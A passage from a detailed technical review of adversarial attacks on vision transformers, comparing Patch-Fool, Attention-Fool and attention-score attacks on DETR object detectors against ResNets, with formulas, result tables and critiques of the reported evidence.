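The same pixels determine a token's key and its value, so a change that makes the key match more queries can also make the value less harmful. The model then attends more to the patch, but the classification loss falls and the patch causes no error.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a remedy called PCGrad for training one network on several tasks. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative. PCGrad then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. Fu and colleagues use a one-sided version that changes only the attention gradients and so gives priority to the classification loss. Where an attention gradient $g_l$ conflicts with the classification gradient $g_{\mathrm{CE}}$, they replace it with

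$$g_l' = g_l-\frac{g_l\cdot g_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\|g_{\mathrm{CE}}\|^2}\,g_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

Suppose a patch had only two pixel values, with a classification gradient of (1, 0) and a weighted attention gradient of (−3, 2). Their sum is (−2, 2). A small step in that direction lowers the classification loss because it decreases the first value. The dot product of the two gradients is −3, so the projection adds 3×(1, 0) to the attention gradient and gives (0, 2). The new sum is (1, 2), and a small step in that direction raises both the classification loss and the attention.

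The projection doesn't guarantee a good result over 250 steps, so the case for using it rests on experiments. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses. That proof doesn't cover Patch-Fool, which combines the classification loss with one attention term per layer in a network whose loss isn't convex. Adam also rescales the projected gradient before updating the pixels.

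Fu and colleagues ran that experiment on DeiT-B with one patch. Using the classification loss alone left 22.12% accuracy. Adding the attention term with projection lowered this to 18.95%, but simply summing the losses left 63.46%, a much weaker attack. They attribute the failure to poor convergence.

The size of the attention term may be part of the reason. DeiT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a patch with average attention contributes about 0.3 to the objective after multiplication by $\alpha$. A patch that received all the attention in the model would contribute about 57, whereas the cross-entropy of a model that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes is 6.9. The plain sum can therefore reward attention far more than misclassification. A smaller $\alpha$ might also have helped, so the comparison doesn't prove that projection is necessary.

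### One patch against DeiT and ResNet

Fu and colleagues ran their main tests on 2,500 random images from the ImageNet validation set, using the official pretrained weights of three DeiT and three ResNet models. They compared models of similar size. *In Transformer We Trust?* criticises many early comparisons for setting large, heavily pretrained transformers against smaller convolutional networks. Matching the sizes avoids part of that problem, but the training recipes still differed.

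A ResNet has no attention weights, so Patch-Fool chooses patches for it by saliency, the average size of the loss gradient over a patch's pixels. Patch-Fool also tests saliency and random choice on the transformers. This table shows accuracy in percent under attacks that use only the classification loss, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy with two patches.

| Model | One random patch | One patch by saliency | One patch by attention | Two patches, lowest |
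|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 | 0.12 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 | 0.20 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 | 1.32 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 | – | 2.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 | – | 6.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 | – | 7.41 |

When the patch is chosen in the most damaging way for each model, DeiT-S keeps 6.25% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 24.00%. This 17.75-point gap (the paper's text gives 16.31) reverses the ranking under faint PGD noise, where DeiT-S was 18.7 points ahead.

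The reversal is less consistent than Fu and colleagues claim. With one patch, DeiT-B and ResNet-152 are only half a point apart, which is less than the standard error of about 0.8 points for 2,500 images. The transformer is clearly weaker only when the attacker uses two patches or chooses a single patch at random.

### How much of the effect comes from attention

The attacks in the table use attention only to choose the patch, so they aren't attention-based by the definition used here. Only the experiment on DeiT-B includes the attention term, and its results show the effect of adding one component at a time.

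| Attack on DeiT-B with one patch | Accuracy (%) | Further drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.90 | – |
| Random patch, classification loss | 24.76 | 57.14 |
| Most attended patch, classification loss | 22.12 | 2.64 |
| Most attended patch, attention term added with projection | 18.95 | 3.17 |

A plain patch attack at a random position accounts for about 91% of the total drop in accuracy. The choice of patch and the attention term together add less than six percentage points. Most of the damage therefore comes from letting the attacker change one patch without limit. The attention term probably has a real effect, but it amounts to 79 images out of 2,500 on one model. With four patches, accuracy is 0.04% with or without the attention term.

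These figures measure what an explicit attention objective adds to the attack, not how much attention matters inside the model. A patch optimised only on the output loss can still draw attention, as Lovisotto and colleagues note of a conventional patch attack by Gu and colleagues. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defence paper, describes adversarial patches in general as drawing attention to themselves. An attacker may therefore get much of the change in attention without optimising for it.

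The small benefit of choosing by attention also has two possible explanations. Position may matter little in a transformer, since every token can attend to every other token from the first layer on. Alternatively, position may matter a lot, but attention doesn't reliably identify the best one. Fu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a patch but didn't search all 196, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

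In convolutional networks, an exhaustive search finds patch positions that cause errors far more often than a quick rule does. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) tested ready-made 50×50-pixel patches at positions all over ImageNet photos. With one of these patches at a random position, ResNet-50 misclassified 39% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Placing the patch over the object, using a separate segmentation model, raised this to 46%. For 84% of the images, there was at least one position where the patch caused an error. The paper's text reports that the segmentation rule gains an average of 8 percentage points over random placement, but its results for patches of this size show gains of only 3 to 7 points. The study did not test transformers.

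Fu and colleagues found that the effect of an optimised patch depends on its position. They optimised a change for the centre patch and applied it elsewhere in the same image. It still worked fairly well on neighbouring patches but poorly on distant ones, so an attacker who moves the patch has to optimise it again.

Later attacks have kept the idea of choosing a location by attention, with different rules:

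- *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) places a patch using a Grad-CAM heat map from a surrogate ResNet-50, so its guide is a relevance heat map and not attention weights.
- *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) attacks models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. One version restricts the changes to the patches with the highest attention.
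- *PA-Attack* (2026) targets the image encoders of vision-language models. It ranks patches by the class token's attention, averaged over heads, where Patch-Fool counts all queries. It also updates the ranking during the attack, because the altered image changes the attention.

A patch can receive a lot of attention from other patches but little from the class token, so Patch-Fool and PA-Attack may select different patches in the same image.

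### Token attacks without an attention term

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, had already attacked whole tokens without using attention. They rank the patches by the size of the loss gradient, select the top few and change their pixels to raise the output loss. When the attack changed one 16×16 patch with no limit on the size of the change, accuracy was 13.62% for ViT, 17.27% for DeiT, 19.90% for ResNet-50 and 49.50% for ResNet-101.

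Joshi and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to such attacks, with ResNets ahead by up to about 30 points. That gap depends on ResNet-101. DeiT and ResNet-50 are only 2.6 points apart, far less than the two ResNets are from each other, and with 300 test images that difference is close to the standard error of either figure. The results confirm that rewriting one patch is enough to fool a transformer most of the time, even with no attention term in the objective.

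They also tried five patches smaller than a token. The transformers did as well as the ResNets or better against these, but the ResNets did better as the patches approached the size of a token.

### Fewer pixels or smaller changes

Fu and colleagues studied the same question with two variants of Patch-Fool. *Sparse Patch-Fool* lets the attacker change only $k$ pixels. It gives every pixel a score, changes the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores and the pixel changes together during optimisation. *Mild Patch-Fool* lets the attacker change every pixel in the patch but limits the strength of the change by clipping or scaling it after each step.

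With the mild variant, the ranking of DeiT-S and ResNet-50 depends on the strength. The table gives accuracy in percent with one patch.

| Largest change per value | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83 | 51.16 |
| 16/255 | 60.62 | 43.71 |
| 32/255 | 45.83 | 35.18 |
| 128/255 | 14.50 | 24.64 |
| No limit | 6.25 | 24.00 |

The transformer is 15.7 points ahead at 8/255 and 10.1 points behind at 128/255. An ℓ2 limit produces the same reversal. At a length of 0.5, DeiT-S keeps 67.23% and ResNet-50 keeps 49.84%, while at a length of 6 they keep 9.74% and 24.09%. With four patches, the transformer falls behind at a lower strength, somewhere between 16/255 and 32/255. (The paper's two-patch results are less reliable, because DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S have identical entries at both 8/255 and 16/255, probably through a copying error.)

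ResNet-50's accuracy hardly changes between 128/255 and no limit. The network may still classify some images correctly no matter how the chosen patch is changed, or the search may have stalled. The second possibility is a reason to try restarts or other patch positions before relying on the 24%.

In the sparse variant, which model is more robust depends on how many pixels the attacker may change within a single patch. At 0.05% of the image, or about 25 pixels, DeiT-S keeps 68.99% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 57.01%. At 0.3%, or about 150 of the patch's 256 pixels, DeiT-S falls to 26.84% and ResNet-50 to 30.69%.

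Fu and colleagues also fixed the number of altered pixels at 0.5% of the image, just under one full patch, and let the attacker spread them over more patches.

| Patches available | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | All 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S (%) | 7.89 | 3.61 | 1.72 | 1.44 | 2.64 | 3.57 |
| ResNet-50 (%) | 24.00 | 6.93 | 3.21 | 1.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Patch-Fool concludes that transformers are weaker when the changes within a patch are dense and strong, and more robust when they are sparse or faint. This fits how transformers process images, because a heavily altered patch becomes one heavily altered token that all the others can attend to.

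However, some of the results in this table reflect the attack's search rather than the models. An attacker who may use all 196 patches can still put every change into the best 16, so the extra freedom can't make the strongest possible attack weaker. Yet DeiT-S's accuracy rises from 1.44% to 3.57%, so the optimiser must have missed better solutions. The same happens with ResNet-50 at 0.05%, where accuracy rises from 38.54% with 32 patches to 49.20% with all of them. At 0.5%, where the transformer does better, its accuracy is still under 4%.

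Joshi and colleagues' results support the reversal for small patches but not for scattered pixels. When they changed 256 pixels anywhere in the image, the convolutional ResNet-50 kept 13.95% accuracy, compared with 4.65% for DeiT. Fu and colleagues reduced ResNet-50 to 0.16% with about the same number of pixels, which suggests that the earlier attack on it was too weak, although the two groups may have used different ResNet-50 weights.

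The groups also disagree about which model withstands faint changes better. Joshi and colleagues report that changing five patches by one grey level leaves DeiT with 6.31% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 31.22%. Fu and colleagues changed four patches by up to eight grey levels (8/255) and found 28.33% for DeiT-S and 15.02% for ResNet-50. The DeiT result from Joshi and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a limit of one grey level, because PGD noise of about three quarters of a grey level (0.003) leaves DeiT-S with 11.40% even when it covers the whole image, and five patches cover only 2.6% of it. Their setup description mentions eight grey levels, so the actual limit may have been larger than the one given in their results.

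### Tests by other groups

The closest thing to an independent replication is in *ViTGuard*, a paper on detecting attacks by Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024). They ran Patch-Fool with four patches on ViT-Base, after fitting a new output layer for each of three sets of small images, all enlarged to 224×224 pixels.

| Images | Clean accuracy (%) | Under Patch-Fool, four patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.40 | 28.96 |
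| CIFAR-100 | 85.87 | 7.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 85.03 | 15.09 |

The attack works, but much less well than in the original tests, where four patches reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 0.04%. The models, images and training all differ, so the cause isn't clear. In Sun and colleagues' tests, PGD noise of 0.03 to 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0.05% or less, so Patch-Fool is not the stronger attack in every setting, even on a transformer. They didn't attack any convolutional networks, so their results do not test the reversed ranking.

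No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to rerun Patch-Fool on newer backbones, the large pretrained networks on which others build their classifiers. *STRAP-ViT* tests one of these, DINOv2, but uses plain patch attacks. *Vision Transformers* used realistic patches to hide people from several pretrained transformers, with success rates from 40.04% to over 99% depending on the model. The rates varied with pretraining methods and data, so the 2022 DeiT results may not hold for a newer transformer.

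Architecture could also matter. Jayasundara and colleagues explain that one token can draw attention from every query only if all queries can attend to it. In deformable attention, which some object detectors use, each query attends to only a few sampled positions, so a single patch can't draw attention from the whole image in this way.

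## Attacking attention scores before the softmax: Attention-Fool

Patch-Fool's attention term sums attention weights, which come out of the softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues developed Attention-Fool at about the same time. It raises the attention scores that go into the softmax, which give an attacker far more gradient than the weights do. The softmax also helps explain why attacks on the output loss mostly change what a patch's token passes on, rather than how much attention it receives.

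### Two paths for the gradient

An output-loss attack follows the gradient from the loss back through every attention layer to the pixels. In each head, a small change to the image can alter token $i$'s output, the sum of the values $v_j$ weighted by $a_{ij}$, in two ways:

$$\delta o_i=\underbrace{\sum_j \delta a_{ij}\,v_j}_{\text{through the weights}}+\underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,\delta v_j}_{\text{through the values}}$$

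In the first term, the model mixes the same content in new proportions, while in the second it mixes changed content in the original proportions.

Lovisotto and colleagues measured how large the first path's gradient is compared with the second's in pretrained ViT and DeiT models. On a natural image, the median ratio in the first six layers lay between 0.027 and 0.066, so the path through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller. PGD then treats the attention weights almost as constants and works mainly on the values. (Some attacks on unseen models drop the path through the weights on purpose.)

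The imbalance shrinks near the output. Over 100 images, ViT-B's ratio was 0.033 in layer 5 but 0.249 in layer 12, where the smaller ViT-S reached 0.469. The factor of 20 therefore describes the early and middle layers. It is also a median, so in half of the cases the path through the weights is stronger than the factor indicates.

Although the gradient through attention is small, an attack that uses only the output loss can still shift attention if it runs long enough. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, ran such an attack on DeiT with an adversarial patch for 10,000 steps. Rollout maps showed that the patch attracted the model's attention. Maps of the size of the output's gradient at each pixel still centred mainly on the object, but the largest value fell inside the 16×16 patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-S and 0.17% for ResNet-50.

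### The slope of the softmax

Suppose a query has scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for four tokens, and the last token covers the attacker's patch. Its attention weight is

$$\frac{e^0}{e^2+e^1+e^0+e^0}=\frac{1}{12.1}\approx 0.08$$

If the attacker raises its score to 6, the weight becomes 403.4/414.5, or about 0.97.

Getting from 0 to 6 by following a gradient is harder if the objective is the weight itself. When a token's score $s$ rises slightly, its weight $a$ rises at the rate

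$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s}=a(1-a)$$

This slope is largest at $a=0.5$ and nearly zero when $a$ is close to 0 or 1. The table shows the slope for the last token in the example, with the other three scores fixed.

| Score of the patch's token | Attention weight | Slope of the weight | Slope of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.076 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
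| 6 | 0.97 | 0.026 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 1 |

Only a loss on the weight has its gradient multiplied by the third column, so at a score of −4, the score loss gives about 600 times as much gradient. The low end of the table matters most in practice because, with 197 tokens, the average attention weight is 0.005, and a patch usually starts where the slope is about a fiftieth of its maximum. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ doesn't reliably prevent this, and *Escaping the Gradient Vanishing* (2021) describes the same flat regions as an obstacle to training.

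At the high end, the flat slope does the attacker little harm, because the patch's token already has nearly all the weight. A loss on scores, however, keeps growing after the weight has reached 0.97, so the attacker can waste effort on heads that the patch already dominates. In 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues found that scores have the same advantage over weights in object detectors as in classifiers.

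### When one key can capture every query

A usable gradient only helps if some change to the patch can raise its score for most queries at once. Lovisotto and colleagues used an artificial setting with random tokens to study when this is possible. Each token has $d$ entries with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Its query is the token multiplied by $-w$, and its key is the token multiplied by $w$. The attacker may change each entry of one token by up to $\varepsilon$ and succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token a weight of 0.99 or more. The attacker needs a smaller $\varepsilon$ when $w$, $d$ or $|\mu|$ is larger.

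The score formula shows why. If the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every entry of the token, the score that query $i$ gives it changes by

$$\Delta s_i=\frac{w^2\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\sum_{m=1}^{d}x_{im}$$

where $x_{im}$ are the entries of token $i$. Across the queries, this change has a mean of $w^2\varepsilon\mu\sqrt d$ and a standard deviation of $w^2\varepsilon$.

When $w=\varepsilon=1$, $d=64$ and the inputs are centred ($\mu=0$), the patch's score changes by 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, so it falls for about half of the queries. If $\mu=1$ instead, the score rises by 8 on average with the same standard deviation, so it rises for practically every query. A rise of 8 multiplies the token's attention weight relative to any unaltered token by $e^8$, about 3,000.

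Large projection weights and a high dimension make the change bigger, and off-centre inputs make it go the same way for all queries. Such inputs push the queries into one cluster and the keys into another. All the queries then lie in nearly the same direction from the patch's key, so the attacker can move the key towards all of them at once. If the clusters overlap, moving the key towards some queries moves it away from others.

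Trained models clearly meet the first condition. For each layer, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices, which is the most the product can stretch any vector. In layer 1 of ViT-B, this value is 0.80 with random weights. After training, it is 60.96 in layer 1 and falls to 4.83 by layer 6. In DeiT-B, it is 175.28 in layer 1 and 28.72 in layer 6. The dimension is fairly large by design, at 64 per head in ViT-B.

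The evidence for off-centre inputs is less direct. Lovisotto and colleagues argue from the architecture, since the normalisation layer before self-attention adds a learned shift and many implementations also add learned constants to the queries and keys. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested the effect of a shift by adding the same vector to every input of an untrained layer. As the vector grew, the scores moved away from zero and the attention became more concentrated. They also measured how closely the tokens' vectors align in trained models. Two of the four vision transformers they tested, including DeiT, showed clear alignment in at least some layers, but ViT showed little in any layer. The constants inside ViT's attention layers could still separate its queries from its keys, so a tester would have to measure the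 queries and keys themselves.

In *QUEST*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) point out that a longer key also draws more attention in general, and that keys can keep growing during training. They fix every key at length 1 so that no token can "steal attention globally", but an attacker could still point a key of length 1 at a tight cluster of queries. They tested their model against noise attacks, including AutoAttack, but not against Attention-Fool.

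Finally, every query has to be able to attend to the patch. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) tried a patch attack modelled mainly on Attention-Fool against a detector with deformable attention, where each query attends to only a few positions. Patches of up to 48×48 pixels did little damage. However, their formula for the earlier attacks uses attention weights, so their version may have been weaker than the original.

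### From one head to the whole model

Attention-Fool has two main losses. The all-query loss is the average score that the patch's token $p$ receives from all $n$ queries in head $h$ of layer $l$. The class-token loss counts only the score from the class token $c$:

$$L^{hl}_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s^{hl}_{jp},\qquad L^{hl}_{\text{cls}}=s^{hl}_{cp}$$

The class-token loss targets the class token's query, which affects the prediction most directly because the model computes the class scores from the class token alone.

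An attacker can't know in advance which head is the easiest to fool. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore combine all heads and layers with a smooth maximum:

$$L=\log\sum_{l}\sum_{h}e^{L^{hl}}$$

If two heads have losses of 3 and 1, the smooth maximum is 3.13, and its gradient puts 88% of the weight on the first head and 12% on the second. A mean would give each head 50%, which can favour small changes everywhere over a large change in a few heads. An ordinary maximum would put all the weight on the first head.

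Before computing these scores, Attention-Fool divides each head's queries by their average length, and does the same with the keys. Otherwise a head with long vectors could outweigh the others. Without this normalisation, adding the all-query loss to ordinary PGD raises ViT-B's robust accuracy from 13.5% to 81.7%, close to its clean accuracy of 85.0%. Anyone who reimplements the attack without the normalisation step could easily conclude that the model is robust.

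The smooth maximum matters less. With the stronger version of PGD described below, ViT-B's accuracy falls to 0.1% whether the attack uses a smooth maximum or a plain mean over heads and layers. With an ordinary maximum, accuracy is 45.5%. Perhaps the normalised scores differ so little between heads that the smooth maximum behaves almost like a mean.

Attacking a single layer is usually weaker than attacking all of them, with some exceptions. With the all-query loss, attacking layer 1 alone reduces ViT-B's accuracy to 0.0%, but attacking layer 2 alone leaves it at 39.1%. On DeiT-B, the best single layer to attack is layer 8. No pattern holds across models, so a tester would have to try each layer separately or attack them all at once.

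### The same patch with and without the attention term

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the losses on 1,000 ImageNet images, with one 16×16 patch in the top-left corner. The attacker could set the patch's pixels to any value and ran 250 PGD steps, with a step size that started at 8/255 and gradually shrank. A second version of PGD used momentum, in which each step follows a running average of past gradients instead of only the latest one. The table below shows accuracy in percent. In it, "384" marks models that take 384×384-pixel images, where the patch covers 0.17% of the picture.

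| Model | Clean | Output loss | + all-query loss | + class-token loss | Momentum, output loss | Momentum, + all-query loss | Momentum, + class-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
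| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | – | 49.0 | – | – |

The comparison is cleaner than most in this field because the budget, position and number of steps stay fixed, so only the objective differs within each version of PGD.

On ViT-B, adding the class-token loss to ordinary PGD lowers accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. Adding momentum instead lowers it to 3.1%, without an attention term. A tester who ran only ordinary PGD as a baseline would therefore credit the attention term with a 10.9-point drop, even though momentum alone achieves nearly the same result. Adding the attention term to the momentum attack still strengthens it, reducing the number of correctly classified images from 31 to 1.

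The optimiser matters even more for attacks on DeiT-B. Momentum lowers accuracy by 19.2 points, and the class-token loss then lowers it from 16.8% to 13.1%. A tester should therefore improve the optimiser before adding an attention term.

The all-query loss weakens the attack on DeiT-B, raising accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. With 1,000 images, each of these figures has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so that rise alone could be chance. But when the patch is in the centre of the image, the all-query loss raises accuracy from 20.9% to 28.5%, too large a rise to attribute to chance, while the class-token loss lowers it to 11.7%. Attention from all the other patches may not matter much for DeiT-B's prediction, in which case the attacker is using the same 768 pixel values for two competing goals.

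This doesn't mean that an attention term can make a model safer. A tester can run the plain, all-query and class-token versions of the attack and count an image as broken if any succeeds, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

The conditions for capture also don't predict which model is weaker. DeiT-B has larger singular values than ViT-B in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues list, yet it keeps more accuracy under every version of the attack. Large projection weights make it possible for one key to capture many queries, but something else determines how much accuracy the model loses as a result.

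Attention-Fool is also less useful when the attacker wants the model to predict a specific wrong class. With momentum, the class-token loss raised the success rate of such an attack from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B and from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-B, but slightly lowered it on DeiT-T. The experiments covered only one target class.

### Does the comparison with Patch-Fool isolate the softmax?

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's loss with the patch in the same corner, using momentum PGD instead of Adam. This attack reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 17.5% and DeiT-B's to 52.9%. They took this as confirmation that attention weights are a poor target.

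Vanishing gradients don't fully explain this result, because the output loss alone left only 3.1% and 16.8%. If the attention term's gradient had simply vanished, the attack should have been about as strong as the plain one. Adding the term weakened the attack, so its gradient must sometimes have been large enough to move the pixels in the wrong direction. That could happen once the patch's attention weight reaches the steep middle of the softmax. The vanishing gradient is still a good reason to use attention scores, but a conflict between the attention term and the output loss probably explains part of this gap.

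Patch-RS, a gradient-free attack that tries random changes to the patch, left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy and DeiT-B with 57.3%, far more than ordinary PGD did. A tester who looks for gradient masking by checking whether a gradient-free attack does better would therefore have found nothing wrong, although PGD missed errors that adding an attention term or momentum could reveal.

### Patch position, patch size and ResNet-50

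Moving the patch from the corner to the centre hardly changes the results for transformers. Under momentum PGD with the output loss, ViT-B goes from 3.1% to 2.4% and DeiT-B from 16.8% to 20.9%, while ResNet-50 drops from 49.0% to 31.1%. Gu and colleagues tried every patch position and found that DeiT-Ti had similar error rates across the image, while ResNet-18 was most vulnerable near the centre. Patch-Fool probably gained so little from choosing its patch by attention because position matters little in a transformer.

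Patch size matters more. With the class-token loss and momentum, an 8×8 patch, which covers only a quarter of the token's pixels, leaves ViT-B with 50.1% accuracy and DeiT-B with 65.3%.

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that all the transformers they tested are considerably less robust than ResNet-50 to a patch in the corner of the image. They used ready-made models, so differences in training could explain the gap. Gu and colleagues ruled this out by training ResNet-50 with exactly the same settings as DeiT-S. An attack on one patch, using only the output loss, fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of the images that both models had originally classified correctly, and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. DeiT-S was therefore more vulnerable to a freely rewritten patch even with matched training and without an attention term in the attack's loss.

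### Attention-Fool on an object detector

The attention term makes a much larger difference on DETR, a detector that passes ResNet features through a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64×64 patch near the top-left corner of 100 photos, covering less than 0.64% of each, and tried to make the detector miss objects elsewhere. They targeted only the first encoder layer, where they expected the ResNet's large feature values to make the transformer brittle. The table shows mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, for two versions of DETR.

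| Objective | DETR with ResNet-50 | DETR with ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.00 | 54.41 |
| Output loss | 34.91 | 31.76 |
| Output loss + all-query loss | 21.03 | 2.07 |
| All-query loss only | 29.52 | 2.05 |

For the ResNet-101 version, the attention loss alone does as much damage as the attention and output losses combined, so the attacker doesn't need the detector's output. With smaller patches, the result depends on the model. At 48×48 pixels, the attention loss alone is no better than the output loss on the ResNet-50 version.

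In a further test, they replaced the attack's target token with the same token from the clean image before it entered the transformer. On the ResNet-101 version, this raised the score under the combined attack from 2.07 to 48.85, but under the output loss alone only from 31.76 to 33.35. Nearly all of the combined attack's damage therefore passes through a single token. The swap restores both that token's key and its value, however, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

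## Attacking attention with faint whole-image changes

Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool let the attacker rewrite a patch completely, so their results don't show what an attention objective can do with faint noise. Noise also allows a cleaner comparison with PGD, because only the objective has to change. Jayasundara and colleagues published the most direct test of this kind in August 2026. They attacked object detectors, for which earlier attention attacks had used visible patches. (The attack in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026), for example, puts a patch on the object itself.)

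### Detection transformers and mean average precision

DETR, the detector that Lovisotto and colleagues attacked with patches, works in three stages. A convolutional backbone turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, which become the tokens. An encoder with six self-attention layers then exchanges information between the tokens. A decoder predicts boxes from the encoder's output, each with a class and a confidence. DETR has no class token, so the decoder draws on the tokens from the whole image.

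Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the real object's box enough. The overlap measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two 10×10 boxes offset sideways by 2 units share 80 square units and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67.

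Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision summarises how precision changes with recall for one class as the detector accepts less confident boxes. On COCO, a collection of photos with 80 classes of labelled objects, mAP is the average over all classes and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The offset box in the example would count as correct at only the four lowest thresholds.

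### Four ways to corrupt a row of scores

The attack by Jayasundara and colleagues targets the attention scores at tokens that lie on objects:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and keep the boxes with a confidence above 0.5.
2. Select the tokens whose positions fall inside those boxes.
3. For each selected token and each head, take the row of attention scores in the final encoder layer and compute a corrupted version of it.
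4. Run PGD for ten steps within a limit of 8/255, starting from random noise, to bring the real scores closer to the corrupted ones.

The corrupted rows stay fixed during the attack. With $O$ for the selected tokens, $H$ for the number of heads and $S$ for the number of tokens, the attacker minimises the mean squared difference

$$\frac{1}{H\,|O|\,S}\sum_{h}\sum_{t\in O}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\big(s^{h}_{tj}(x+\delta)-s^{\star h}_{tj}\big)^2$$

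where $\delta$ is the noise and the star marks the corrupted scores. The objective contains no detection loss, so the attacker never checks whether the predicted boxes are getting worse.

The table shows the four kinds of corruption for a row with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Target | Rule | Corrupted scores | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean row | – | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Dispersion | Set every score to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
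| Re-ranking | Subtract each score from the highest one | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| Permutation | Shuffle the scores at random | 1, 0, 2 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 |
| Peak suppression | Give the highest score to the least attended token and the lowest to all others | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 |

If dispersion worked perfectly, every object token would receive the same average of all the values. A token on a dog and a token on a car would then get the same content from that layer's attention, but each would keep its own earlier content through the residual connection.

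The dispersion objective is stricter than necessary. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a row of sevens spreads attention as evenly as a row of zeros. The squared difference still penalises the sevens, so the attacker may use part of the perturbation budget on a shift in scores that doesn't affect attention.

### Results on DETR

DETR-R50 is DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone. DINO-Swin-L is a later detector with a large Swin transformer backbone, and is not the DINOv2 image encoder. The table gives mAP without noise, under random noise and under each of the four targets, with all noise kept within 8/255.

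| Detector | No noise | Random noise | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Peak suppression | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 2.58 |
| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 1.59 | 9.22 |

Random noise of the same size lowers DETR-R50's score by only 2.2 points, so the damage comes from the optimised pattern. The best earlier result that Jayasundara and colleagues cite for DETR-R50 at this budget is 4.1, from AFOG, an attack that uses the detection loss. Their own attack beats that even with a quarter of the noise budget or half the steps.

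The advantage depends on targeting the attention scores rather than the attention weights, where the softmax weakens the gradient. With the same targets set for the weights, dispersion left 7.96 mAP and re-ranking left 7.45. Both attacks were weaker than AFOG, so a tester who had tried only weights would have concluded that the detection loss was the better objective.

The choice of layer matters less. Dispersion in the final encoder layer lowers mAP to 0.97, compared with 1.03 for all six layers and between 2.57 and 7.36 for any single earlier layer. The final layer is probably the best target because the decoder reads its output directly.

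Jayasundara and colleagues argue that the weakness must lie in the attention structure itself because four such different targets all work, but this doesn't follow yet. The corrupted rows don't directly change the values, but the noise that produces them first passes through the backbone and five encoder layers, changing the tokens from which the model computes its values. Pushing those tokens far from their clean state in almost any direction might ruin detection. Running the same PGD on the encoder's output vectors, without an attention term, would test that possibility, but the paper doesn't do this.

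### AFOG and the missing baseline

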